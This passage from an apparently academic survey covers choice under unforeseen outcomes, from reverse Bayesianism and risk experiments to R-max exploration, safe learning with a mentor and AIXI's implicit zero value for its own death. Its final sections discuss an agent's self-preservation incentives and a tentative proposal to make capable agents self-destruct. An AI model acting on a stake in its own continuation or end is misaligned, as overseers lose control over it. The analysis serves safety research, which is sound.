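These ratios do not determine how much probability the old states keep. Karni and Vierø allow the agent's sense of ignorance to shrink, grow or stay the same after a discovery. For example, mapping the Earth left fewer regions unknown, while discovering the structure of DNA raised questions nobody had thought to ask. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, liver damage has utility −1 and the old drug's expected utility remains 0.70.

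| Sense of ignorance | Success | Failure | Liver damage | Still unknown | Utility of the unknown at which the drugs tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.80 | 0.15 | not listed | 0.05 | −2 |
| Smaller | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −6 |
| Unchanged | 0.72 | 0.135 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Larger | 0.72 | 0.135 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Success remains 16/3 times as likely as failure in every row, but the choice of drug can change. If liver damage accounts for most of what the agent feared, she can take the new drug even when she values the remaining unknown at −5. If she feels as ignorant as before, the remaining unknown would have to be better than a cure for her to take it.

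An agent who wants a rule for these amounts can find one in the statistics of species sampling, which deals with the chance that the next animal caught belongs to an unknown species. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, examines which of these rules satisfy reverse Bayesianism. In a prominent family of rules, after T observations that include k different kinds of result, the probability that the next result is new is

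(αk + θ)/(T + θ),

and the probability of a kind that has occurred n times is (n − α)/(T + θ). Here θ reflects how strongly the agent expected novelty at the start, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, how much each novelty makes her expect another. (This α is unrelated to the chance of success in the earlier table.)

With α = 0 and θ = 1, a record of 16 successes and 3 failures gives probabilities of 0.80 for success, 0.15 for failure and 0.05 for something new, as for the new drug. If the twentieth patient develops liver damage, the probabilities become 16/21 for success, 3/21 for failure, 1/21 for liver damage and 1/21 for something still unknown. The ratio of success to failure is unchanged, and the chance of another new outcome falls slightly. With α = 0.5, the chance of a new outcome would have risen from 0.10 to about 0.12. Schipper shows that every rule in this family satisfies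 reverse Bayesianism, though some other reasonable-looking rules do not.

A discovery can also give the agent reason to change the old probability ratios. *Reverse Bayesianism* uses the example of Columbus, who could list sinking, turning back and reaching India as possible results of his voyage, but not finding a new continent. Once he knew that a continent lay in the way, reaching India should have seemed much less likely relative to turning back. A defender of the theory can reply that Columbus learned both that such an outcome was possible and where the land was. Only the land's location changed the ratio, and learning it calls for ordinary updating. This reply saves the principle but makes it harder to apply, because real discoveries seldom come without information that calls for ordinary updating.

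The theory constrains the later value of the unknown even less. Karni and Vierø leave the utilities of x and x₁ out of their theorem on discovery because describing how beliefs change doesn't require them, and they remark that adding them would be straightforward. But no axiom connects the two utilities. After the liver damage, an agent who had set u(x) at −1 may set u(x₁) at −5 because the surprise frightened her, or at 0 because she thinks the worst is now known. Her old u(x) also doesn't constrain the value she gives to liver damage itself.

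### Does a surprise change people's attitude to risk?

Comparing u(x₁) with u(x) requires at least that the utilities of the known outcomes stay the same, and the axiom of invariant risk preferences ensures this. When success and failure are the only known outcomes, the axiom requires only that the agent still prefer success. When there is a third, such as partial recovery, her preferences between gambles must also stay the same, so if she was indifferent between a partial recovery and a 60% chance of a full one before the discovery, she must still be indifferent afterwards.

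Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion*, report an experiment in which attitudes did seem to change. The experiment had 508 participants, split between three main groups and some additional ones. In each of 32 rounds, a participant chose between a lottery and a sure amount. The lottery was the same for the first 16 rounds. It usually paid between 6 and 14 euros, but it could also yield a Twix bar, a loss of 1 euro or, with probability 0.001, a loss of 20 euros. The three main groups differed in what the experimenters told them about the lottery. The "unawareness" group at first saw only the four ordinary prizes. They knew the list was incomplete, and learned of the other outcomes by drawing them or when the experimenters revealed them in later rounds.

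In rounds 17 to 32, everyone faced the same new lotteries, each with two prizes and known probabilities. Mengel and colleagues estimated how strongly a lottery's standard deviation, which measures how spread out its prizes are, deterred people from choosing it.

| Group | Participants | Information in rounds 1–16 | Average number of lotteries chosen in rounds 17–32 | Weight against standard deviation |
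|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 104 | all outcomes and probabilities | 9.63 | 0.320 |
| Ambiguity | 100 | all outcomes, no probabilities | 9.17 | 0.478 |
| Unawareness | 106 | some outcomes, no probabilities | 8.91 | 0.587 |

The difference between the unawareness and ambiguity groups is only marginally significant (p = 0.054), but both differ clearly from the risk group. The unawareness group chose lotteries more often than the other groups did when the standard deviation was below about 3.8, and less often when it was above that.

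Three more groups helped narrow down the explanation. The result was similar when a possible gain of 20 euros replaced the loss of 20, so the effect does not depend on the largest surprise being bad. People who had full information about a first lottery with about three times the variance behaved like the risk group, and so did 32 people who skipped the first 16 rounds.

Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, expected to confirm the effect and did not find it. Their 437 participants, at the University of California, Davis, made 16 choices between a lottery and sure amounts, then 16 with a different lottery, then the first 16 again. The repeated lottery had five prizes between $0 and $21. Only the middle part differed between the five groups:

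- One group saw the whole lottery.
- One did not see the prizes of $0 and $8 and did not know that anything was missing.
- One knew that two prizes were missing.
- One knew that prizes were missing, but not how many.
- One saw all the prizes but not how likely the two lowest were.

Ma and Schipper stated how likely each prize was relative to the least likely one, because probabilities that added up to less than one would have revealed that something was missing. They then estimated each person's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that the person finds as good as the lottery. In the last part, none of the four groups with missing information differed significantly from the fully informed group. The largest difference, before they controlled for personal characteristics, was about one standard error. They also found no significant change within individuals in the three groups with hidden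 prizes. They did find a significant change in the group with missing likelihoods, but only among people whose choices were consistent in both parts, who made up about a third of all participants.

Ma and Schipper suggest that the earlier result may come from a difference in design. Mengel and colleagues' participants went from a lottery with seven outcomes to lotteries with two, and those who had already encountered hidden outcomes may have suspected that the later lotteries had some too. That would make them cautious about the unknown rather than more averse to known risks. Karni and Vierø adopt this explanation, which would leave their axiom intact because the axiom allows u(x) to change.

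There are several reasons to doubt that suspicion explains the effect. Mengel and colleagues told everyone that the later lotteries had no hidden outcomes, and the probabilities on the screen added up to one. Suspicion should have faded as rounds passed without a surprise, but the effect was stronger in the last eight rounds. A person who suspects a hidden loss also has reason to avoid every lottery, whereas the unawareness group took more of the low-spread ones. However, Mengel and colleagues ran their three main treatments one after another, to keep participants from discussing the differences, so some of the effect could reflect differences in who signed up at each time.

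The two experiments may not conflict much. The lottery that Ma and Schipper repeated had a standard deviation of 5.07, not far above the point where the effect found by Mengel and colleagues changes direction. Their estimates imply that exposure to hidden outcomes would lower the certainty equivalent of such a lottery by only about 0.23 euros, compared with 0.87 euros at a standard deviation of 8. This comparison is rough because the stakes and currencies differ, but it suggests that a single lottery of this kind was poorly suited to detecting the effect. The size of Ma and Schipper's estimates is also uncertain. They report average certainty equivalents of around $7, which cannot be right as dollar amounts because no sure payment was below $9. They call their own test weak and add that hidden prizes in a laboratory are hardly comparable to life-changing discoveries.

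Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) tested the rule about beliefs in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*. People did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism when the world after the surprise still contained elements of the old one. When the surprise could mean that the old regime had ended, participants eventually abandoned their earlier probabilities altogether. This fits the case of Columbus, whose discovery changed what he should have believed about the route as well as what he could find on it. An earlier version of the study, also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, reports two preregistered experiments in which participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when it was reasonably unforeseeable. If they gave such events no probability, their choices could not reveal a value for x.

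## Should every unknown outcome get the same value?

Under Karni and Vierø's axioms, an agent gives the unknown the same value whichever act leads to it. Vierø (2022) drops this result in *Lost in objective translation* because people expect good surprises from some acts and bad ones from others. For example, someone may look forward to the unforeseen results of using artificial intelligence in radiology but dread those of using it in warfare. Expectations about medicines differ too. Sildenafil was in clinical trials for a circulatory disease when an unexpected side effect led to its use as Viagra, while sceptics of the COVID-19 vaccines feared harmful effects that nobody had seen.

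### Two vaccines that look the same

In Vierø's example, a person is deciding whether to be vaccinated, and the known outcomes are "healthy" and "sick". An observer who adds x counts nine states, as with the two drugs. But the person may divide x into a good surprise, P, and a bad one, N. Each act then has four possible results, so there are 4² = 16 states. The observer's single state in which both acts lead to something new becomes four states for the person, because each act's surprise may be good or bad.

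The observer can check whether a new effect has appeared, but not whether the person expected it to be good or how she feels about it now. Nobody could settle a bet on "something terrible we have never heard of", because the two sides might disagree about whether it was terrible. P and N therefore can't appear in the bets economists use to infer utilities.

Now suppose two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions but different names. The person expects a good surprise from the first and a bad one from the second. The table uses invented values of 1 for being healthy, 0 for being sick, 2 for P and −4 for N.

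| What happens | Probability | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy with either | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Sick with either | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Good surprise from 1, bad from 2 | 0.04 | 2 | −4 |
| Bad surprise from 1, good from 2 | 0.01 | −4 | 2 |
| Expected utility | | 0.94 | 0.76 |

If she values going without a vaccine at 0.85, she prefers vaccine 1 to none and none to vaccine 2. An observer who sees no difference between the vaccines will record that she prefers a vaccine to none and none to a vaccine. In a one-value model, each vaccine is worth 0.90 + 0.05u(x), so her first preference requires u(x) to be above −1 and her second requires u(x) to be below −1. The observer would conclude that she is irrational, although she maximises expected utility over the states as she sees them.

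Consistency doesn't make her expectations sensible. If the vaccines differ only in name, she has no evidence that their unknown effects differ, and a doctor might reasonably try to change her mind. Vierø's model can represent such expectations but includes no test of whether they are reasonable. Steele and Stefánsson's appeal to track records could justify different expectations for radiology and warfare, for example, but not for the two vaccines.

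A one-value rule can explain some of these choices if the weight of the unknown varies between acts. In a model by Halpern and colleagues, an agent who suspects that her causal theories are incomplete values act a at

(1 − ξ(a)) · E(a) + ξ(a) · v*,

where E(a) is the act's expected value according to her theories, v* is her value for unknown outcomes, and ξ(a) is the weight she gives them for that act. For both vaccines, E(a) is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If v* is −2 and the weights are 0.02 for vaccine 1 and 0.05 for vaccine 2, the vaccines are worth about 0.89 and 0.80, and the agent chooses as before. But she can't welcome the unknown in one vaccine and fear it in the other, because v* is either above 0.947 or below it.

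### What remains of expected utility

Vierø's agent ranks courses of action (such as taking a vaccine), bets that pay only in known outcomes, and lotteries over both. All the agent's preferences must satisfy the usual requirements of order, continuity and independence.

Three further conditions apply only to the bets in known outcomes. They are versions of Karni and Vierø's axioms of extended indifference, monotonicity and nontriviality. Nontriviality now requires her to care which prize she gets in at least three states. Her preferences between these bets then determine the probabilities of the observer's states and the utilities of the known outcomes.

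The last two conditions apply to all acts and concern her preferences given that a particular event occurs. If she would prefer one act to another given each of two events that can't both occur, she must also prefer it given that one or the other occurs. If two acts are equally good if some event doesn't occur, her overall preference between them must match her preference given that it does.

Vierø proves that the choices of an agent who meets all eight conditions fit the formula

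EU(a) = Σ π(s) · u(a(s)) + Σ π(s) · uₓ(s, a).

The first sum covers the states in which act a has a known outcome, and the second covers those in which it leads to something new. The value of the unknown, uₓ(s, a), may depend on both the state and the act, so two acts that lead to "something new" in the same states can differ in value. Karni and Vierø's theory is the special case in which uₓ is constant. They require indifference between all bets with the same chances of the same prizes, including x, whereas Vierø requires it only when the prizes are known.

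In the original two-drug example, the new drug has an unknown effect in s7 (probability 0.035), where the old drug would have worked, and in s8 (0.015), where it would have failed. A patient who fears x more when a cure is at stake might value it at −3 in s7 and −1 in s8. The new drug is then worth 0.80 − 0.105 − 0.015 = 0.68, and he takes the old one. The drugs tie whenever the average of the two values, weighted 7 to 3, is −2, so a single value would be enough for this decision. Separate values matter when he compares two new drugs, or when an observer uses his choice about one to predict his choice about the other.

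Such predictions become difficult if every act can have its own value for the unknown, because a patient who accepts one new drug reveals nothing about how he will value the next one's unknown effects. Vierø's test at least detects when an agent needs several values. An observer looks for two acts that have the same known outcome in every state except one, where both lead to something new. If the agent prefers one of them, she must perceive more than one unknown.

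The test can't show how many unknown outcomes an agent distinguishes. Suppose she distinguishes three, worth −4, −1 and 2, and gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The middle one is exactly as good as an even chance of the other two, so her choices match those of someone who recognises only the best and the worst and gives each probability 0.5. Vierø sees a practical advantage in this, since an analyst needs only two unknowns and can represent the rest as mixtures. Those two still need values, which Vierø leaves to the agent.

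### The worst known outcome of each act

A rule can instead take the value from outcomes the agent already knows. Alon (2015), in *Worst-case expected utility*, describes an agent who behaves as if she had added one state to her list, in which an unforeseen event occurs and every act yields its own worst known outcome. If this state has probability ε, the value of act a is

V(a) = (1 − ε) · EU(a) + ε · min u(a),

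where EU(a) is the expected utility over the original states and min u(a) is the lowest utility among the act's known outcomes.

The worst known outcome of either drug is failure, worth 0. With ε at 0.05, the new drug is worth 0.95 × 0.842 = 0.80 and the old one 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, so the agent takes the new drug, as she would at any ε below one. When all acts have the same worst outcome, Alon's rule gives the same ranking as Bordley's Assumption 0.

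The added state can change the choice when the treatments' worst known outcomes differ. Suppose a third treatment is certain to bring a partial recovery worth 0.65. Since this is its only known outcome, it is also its worst, so the treatment's value stays at 0.65 whatever ε is. It beats the new drug once ε exceeds about 0.23.

To use the rule, an agent needs a list of known outcomes for each act and one probability. She never has to value an outcome she can't describe, but she can't allow for an effect worse than anything on the act's list. Fear of such an effect was the only reason to refuse the new drug. The rule also penalises knowledge. If researchers discover that the new drug causes liver damage, worth −1, in one patient in 10,000, its expected utility hardly changes, but its worst known outcome falls from 0 to −1 and its value under the rule falls from 0.80 to about 0.75. A drug that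 nobody had studied so closely would keep the higher value.

Alon presents the rule as expressing the common practice of assuming the worst case. The rule may accurately describe how people choose, even if the practice has these faults. It also departs only slightly from expected utility, because the agent applies the standard formula once she has added the state. As advice, it suits familiar acts, whose lists are already long, better than new ones.

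### A penalty for what the agent does not understand

Walker and Dietz (2018), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, start from a different gap in the agent's knowledge. She knows the range in which every outcome's value must lie, but she can't tell from the states she can describe where in that range an act's outcome will fall. Their example is an oil trader who can think of only two things that might affect the price of oil, peace and war in the Middle East, each of which is compatible with a wide range of prices. She can also bet on a horse, which she is sure will win if it has recovered from tendinitis and lose if it hasn't.

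The trader would rather have $100 if the horse wins than $100 if the oil price rises above $110. She would also rather have $100 if the horse loses than $100 if the price stays at or below $110. Under expected utility, her first choice implies that she thinks a win is more likely than a high price, and her second implies the opposite. Walker and Dietz consider both choices reasonable because she may prefer bets she understands.

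They represent this preference with the formula

V(a) = Σ π(s) · v(φ⁻¹(Eₛ[φ(a)])).

Here v is the agent's utility function for ordinary risks, and φ represents her attitude to uncertainty that her states leave unexplained. Eₛ[φ(a)] is the average of φ over the values she thinks the act might have in state s, and φ⁻¹ converts that average back into a single sure value. If φ is concave (its graph flattens as values rise), she values an unexplained spread of values at less than its average. By Walker and Dietz's definition, she dislikes ignorance only if φ is more concave than v, so that unexplained uncertainty bothers her more than ordinary risk. If φ and v are the same function, the formula reduces to expected utility.

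Suppose the new drug's unforeseen effect, which still has probability 0.05, is worth 0 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4. Its average value is −1.6, above the break-even point of −2. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser values the drug at 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72 and takes it. Now let φ(x) = √(x + 4), and let v(x) = x, since the drug values are already utilities. Then φ is 2 for the harmless effect and 0 for the harmful one, so its average is 1.2 and the equivalent sure value is 1.2² − 4 = −2.56. An agent who uses φ values the new drug at 0.80 − 0.128 = 0.672 and takes the old one.

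If she had been sure that the effect was worth −1.6, she would have counted it at −1.6 and taken the new drug. So under this rule, two unknown effects with the same average can receive different values. Walker and Dietz compare replacing fossil-fuel power plants with wind farms to pouring iron into the oceans to feed plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. If both have the same expected benefits but the iron's benefits vary more widely, a policy-maker who dislikes ignorance will choose the wind farms. In an extended version, φ can also differ between sources of uncertainty, so the trader may be more comfortable with unexplained movements in oil than in a share index.

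The rule requires a range of possible values and a probability distribution over that range for each act in each state, which are hard to specify for an effect nobody can describe. Walker and Dietz reply that people making investment and policy decisions commonly take the set of consequences for granted, for instance as a range of sums of money. They also argue that an agent needs these probabilities to make even obvious comparisons. For example, a 90% cut in greenhouse gas emissions and a 30% cut might each be worth almost anything, so in some models that allow no beliefs about which values are more likely, the policy-maker has to regard the two cuts as equally good.

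φ is also hard to measure, because an observer would have to offer bets that depend on states only the agent has in mind. Walker and Dietz concede that this is probably infeasible in most practical settings, but say that most other theories, including standard expected utility, have the same problem. Vierø's point about verification adds another difficulty, because a bet on how badly a patient will take an unknown side effect can't be settled, unlike a bet on the value of an oil contract, which can be settled from the contract's price.

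### The highest value, for an agent that can try again

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) describe *R-max*, a reinforcement learning algorithm whose default value is the top of the scale. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards which action to take in each situation. Each situation is called a state, so a state here is something the program moves through, not a fact outside its control.

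The algorithm assumes at first that every action in every state earns the highest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state where the agent goes on earning Rmax. In simplified form, its default for action a in state s is

value per step = Rmax if the agent has tried a in s fewer than K times; otherwise, the value estimated from its observations.

The agent follows the plan that would be best if its current model were true. After trying an action K times, it replaces its assumption about that action with what it has observed and makes a new plan.

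A hospital that treats many patients could apply the same idea to the drugs. Success is the best possible result, so the new drug starts with a value of 1, against 0.70 for the old one. This default covers the whole untested drug, not just the 0.05 chance of x. Suppose that treating 100 patients is enough to reveal the new drug's true expected utility. If its unforeseen effect is worth −3, its expected utility is 0.65, and the hospital returns to the old drug after losing 0.05 per patient, or 5 units in total. If the effect is worth 0, its expected utility is 0.80, and the hospital keeps using it and gains 0.10 per patient. With a low default, the hospital would never prescribe the new drug, so it would not find out if the default was too pessimistic. If the new drug was better, the hospital would miss out on 100 units over 1,000 patients.

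Other researchers had used optimistic starting values before, but Brafman and Tennenholtz regarded the practice as lacking a theoretical justification and supplied one. Let p be the probability that the agent's current plan will lead it to an insufficiently tried action within the next T steps. The agent's model is at least as generous as reality, so the plan is worth at least as much in the model as the best plan is in reality. Model and reality differ only if the agent reaches such an action, and then by at most Rmax per step on average. Therefore

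actual average reward ≥ best achievable average reward − p · Rmax.

The agent is already doing nearly as well as it can if p is small, and will probably learn something soon if p is large. It has only a limited number of actions to learn about. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability as close to one as desired, the agent comes near the best achievable average in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. The polynomial can still be very large. For four states, a T of 10 and an error margin of a tenth of Rmax, their formula sets K at about four billion.

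The agent must know Rmax in advance. Brafman and Tennenholtz believe it could instead start with a guess and raise it whenever a reward reached that level, but they say this needs a more rigorous justification. Their other assumption is more restrictive for unconsidered outcomes. The agent always recognises which state it has reached, and the algorithm takes the number of states as an input. The agent doesn't know at first where its actions lead or what they earn, but it has a complete list of the states they could lead to, and an effect that no one has imagined would not be on that list.

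### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The argument for optimism depends on being able to try again. A hospital can use what it learns from its first hundred patients to treat the next thousand, but a patient who dies of an unforeseen effect can't benefit from that knowledge. The default value that helps the hospital learn may be wrong for that patient. Adding iron to the oceans puts everyone in the patient's position, because an unforeseen effect could harm us all and leave no chance to try again.

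Suppose that each trial of an untested action carries a 1% chance of permanent disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in 100 trials is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that keeps the highest default value for 100 trials will probably cause the disaster before it finishes learning about that one action.

Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge the problem and describe a state in which one action is right and any other leads to a state with a very low value. They say their results are mainly of interest where every state can be reached from every other. They measure success by what a plan can achieve from the worst starting state, so an agent that has fallen into such a trap can still meet their standard. They argue that no learner without prior knowledge could be expected to guess the right action the first time.

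The difficulty extends beyond their algorithm. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. They prove that, unless the true environment offers almost maximal rewards for ever, such an agent will eventually cause any given event, including an irreparable accident, or lose the ability to cause it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains informally that the agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure. Once caught, the agent counts as acting optimally, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

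Giving untested actions the lowest value would avoid such accidents, but an agent with this default might never try anything new. Several researchers therefore let the agent rely on a mentor, who can act on its behalf or tell it what to do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a pessimistic agent whose designers can make its probability of avoiding unprecedented events as high as they choose, while it still performs at least as well as its mentor. However, the method is computationally practical only when the agent considers a very simple class of models.

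Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. They multiply these chances to get the overall chance, so one bad round can ruin the total however good the others are. They prove that in general an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn under standard assumptions, the agent's rate of asking and its shortfall relative to the mentor both approach zero. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks when its situation is unlike anything it has experienced, so it has to recognise unfamiliar situations but need not assign them a value.

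A mentor can tell the agent about outcomes that it has overlooked but somebody else understands, but no doctor can do this for the undiscovered effects of a new drug. A cautious mentor might advise against prescribing the drug, but that advice would depend on the mentor's own default value for unknown outcomes.

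## What value does an agent give to its own end?

An agent can never check the value it gives to its own end, because it will not be there to observe the result. Theorists have found that AIXI, an idealised learning agent, acts as if its own end had a value of zero. Nobody chose this value, and it can be the best or the worst on the scale, depending on the agent's other rewards.

### Predictions that do not add up to one

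Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a *percept*, consisting of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every hypothesis that a certain kind of program can express. Each program calculates how likely every possible next percept is, starting from low estimates and raising them as it runs. A hypothesis whose shortest description is K bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so simpler hypotheses count for more. The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually discounting later rewards. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what very capable agents might have in common.

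Some of the programs stop raising their estimates before the probabilities add up to one. No algorithm can pick out all such programs beforehand, for the same reason that none can determine in general whether a program will ever finish. AIXI therefore has to include them, and its own predictions can also sum to less than one. Predictions of this kind form a *semimeasure*. If ν(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e after history h and action a, the missing probability is

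L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

with the sum running over all possible next percepts. This is the *semimeasure loss*.

For example, suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses. One has weight 0.9 and predicts that a light will be on or off with equal probability. The other has weight 0.1 and predicts nothing. The agent then gives "on" and "off" a probability of 0.45 each, and the loss is 0.10.

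### A zero that nobody wrote down

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. By death they mean that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. This fits the mathematics, because a policy turns a history ending in a percept into an action, so the interaction stops if no percept arrives.

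The agent also implicitly assigns a value to death in this sense. The value of a policy is a sum over all future steps and the percepts that might occur at each, where each term is a reward multiplied by its probability and the weight of that step. A history that has stopped adds no further terms. Theorem 5 of the paper compares this environment with one that has an extra percept for being dead, whose probability equals the semimeasure loss. Once this percept occurs, it repeats forever with reward 0, whatever the agent does. The extra terms are therefore all zero, so each policy has the same value in both environments. The agent behaves as if it would earn 0 at every step after its death, although its designers did not specify such a reward and it appears nowhere in the program. The doctor who deleted the unconsidered effect from her calculation without rescaling made the same kind of implicit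 assignment.

Martin and colleagues consider an agent that already knows its environment and has an action that would certainly kill it at once. This action has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative and at least one other action has a positive value, the agent avoids the fatal action (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than 0, so the agent takes the fatal action (Theorem 8). Death therefore has the lowest possible value when rewards range from 0 to 1, and the highest when they range from −1 to 0.

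Subtracting 1 from every reward turns the first range into the second. A positive affine transformation like this normally leaves choices unchanged, but here it can change them, because the value of death stays at 0 while the other rewards shift. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number still leaves choices unchanged, since 0 stays 0.

### The perilous environment

Theorems 7 and 8 concern certain death. When an action carries only a risk of death, the agent's choice can reverse even while all its rewards are positive. An example in Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, makes this easy to calculate. In their "perilous" environment, action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, so the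 weights add up to one. The two simplest policies have the values

always action 1: Σ 2⁻ᵗ · 1 = 1

always action 2: Σ 2⁻ᵗ · 2⁻ᵗ · 2 = 2/3.

In the second sum, the extra 2⁻ᵗ is the probability that the agent is still alive to collect the reward at step t. The agent prefers action 1. It can't do better by switching between the actions, because the weights halve at each step and a surviving agent always faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

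Adding a constant c to both rewards changes the values to 1 + c and (2 + c)/3, which are equal when c is −1/2.

| c | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.6 | 0.4 and 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| −3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 |

At c = −0.6 the agent chooses the action that will probably kill it within a step or two, although it still gets more reward alive than dead. The rewards for the two actions differ by 1 in every row, and only the gap between those rewards and the value of death changes.

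If the agent also earns c at every step after its death, the original order returns. The constant then applies at every step, and since the weights add up to one, it adds exactly c to the value of each policy. The values become 1 + c and 2/3 + c, so action 1 leads by 1/3 whatever c is.

The same calculation shows that giving death a reward of 0 is a strong assumption. If death instead gives d per step while the actions still give 1 and 2, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 + 2d/3, and the agent prefers it whenever d is above 1/2. Setting d to 0 means that death is as far below the safe action as the safe action is below the risky one. A designer who chose 1 and 2 only to show which action gives more reward would have made this judgement about death without noticing. Health economists also commonly set the value of death to 0, but they state this assumption openly.

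Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use the dependence on reward range as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself would be hard. In the perilous environment, however, the sign of the rewards is only a rough guide to how an agent treats risks to itself. The agent with rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, for example, avoids certain death but accepts an even chance of it.

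### Reading the missing probability as ignorance

A program may stop making predictions because it is a bad predictor, rather than because it predicts the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death, and they consider what else an agent could do with the missing probability. It could ignore the programs that stop predicting and rescale the remaining predictions to sum to one, but they find no standard way to do this that keeps the predictions computable from below.

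They develop a different proposal, in which the loss represents ignorance about what happens next. The agent considers every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. The missing probability may therefore go to any continuation of the history so far. To evaluate a policy, the agent uses the *Choquet integral*, which for a utility f that is never negative is

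∫ ν(f ≥ b) db,

with b running from zero upwards. Here ν(f ≥ b) is the probability the semimeasure gives to reaching a utility of at least b. With ordinary probabilities, this integral is just the expected utility. With a semimeasure, the missing probability counts towards reaching b only if every possible continuation reaches it.

Suppose that the agent in the earlier example gets 10 if the light is on and 4 if it is off. It is certain to get at least 4 and has a 0.45 probability of getting 6 more, so the total is 4 + 0.45 × 6 = 6.7. This counts the missing 0.10 of probability as if the light were off. If the missing probability meant death, with a value of 0, the total would be 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 4 = 6.3. If the agent rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1, the total would be 7.

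The Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility under any of the permitted distributions. For an agent that earns rewards, the worst case is therefore that the interaction continues forever at the lowest possible reward, not that it ends. If the possible rewards are never negative and include 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 at every step, and the integral equals the standard value of the policy (Theorem 11 of the paper). The policy then has the same value whether the agent treats the missing probability as death or as ignorance.

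The perilous environment fails this condition because its only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The worst continuation now gives a reward of 1 per step, so always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the Choquet value is higher than 2/3, but the increase is large enough to reverse the choice, since action 1 still has a value of 1. An agent that assumes the worst therefore takes the riskier action, because the worst continuation it considers possible gives the same reward per step as a safe action.

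Adding a constant to every reward no longer changes the choice, since it shifts the lowest reward too. But the choice now depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If she adds 0 to the list, the value of action 2 falls back to 2/3 and the agent chooses action 1 again, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0. Alon's rule, which adds a state where each act yields its worst known outcome, has a similar weakness.

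Wyeth and Hutter's main argument for the Choquet integral concerns computability. A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce estimates of it that never fall and that approach the true value, though there may be no way to tell how close they are. Theorem 16 assumes that the utility function is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable, and that the agent's predictions are lower semicomputable. The Choquet value of a policy is then lower semicomputable too, and so is the highest value that any policy can achieve. This is because the agent treats all unassigned probability as going to the worst outcome it could, so running the program longer and assigning more of that probability can never lower the estimate.

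This argument fails if missing probability means death and some rewards are negative. The missing probability then counts as 0, which is better than a negative reward, so further calculation may lower the total. The standard value is therefore generally not lower semicomputable. However, Wyeth and Hutter note that the best existing approximations to AIXI don't need lower semicomputability, so their theorem doesn't directly improve those approximations. They also concede that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism about it.

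Their framework also lets a designer assign a utility to every history that stops, instead of accepting 0 or the value of the worst continuation. It is the only one of these methods that makes the value of the agent's end an explicit decision. It also covers preferences that the Choquet integral cannot represent. Under the integral, a history that stops is worth exactly as much as its worst continuation, so the agent can never prefer its own end over the worst possible future.

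The utility function must be continuous, which means roughly that events very late can change the utility only slightly. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that earns 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. It should press the button at some point, but it would always earn more by waiting one more step.

### Why a survivor comes to think it is safe

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent can't use experience in the usual way to correct a bad estimate of its chance of dying. Every environment with a risk of death has a safe twin, which rescales the probabilities of the percepts so that they add up to one. Theorem 10 shows that the agent's belief in the risky environment, relative to its belief in the twin, never increases. It falls each time the agent survives a real risk.

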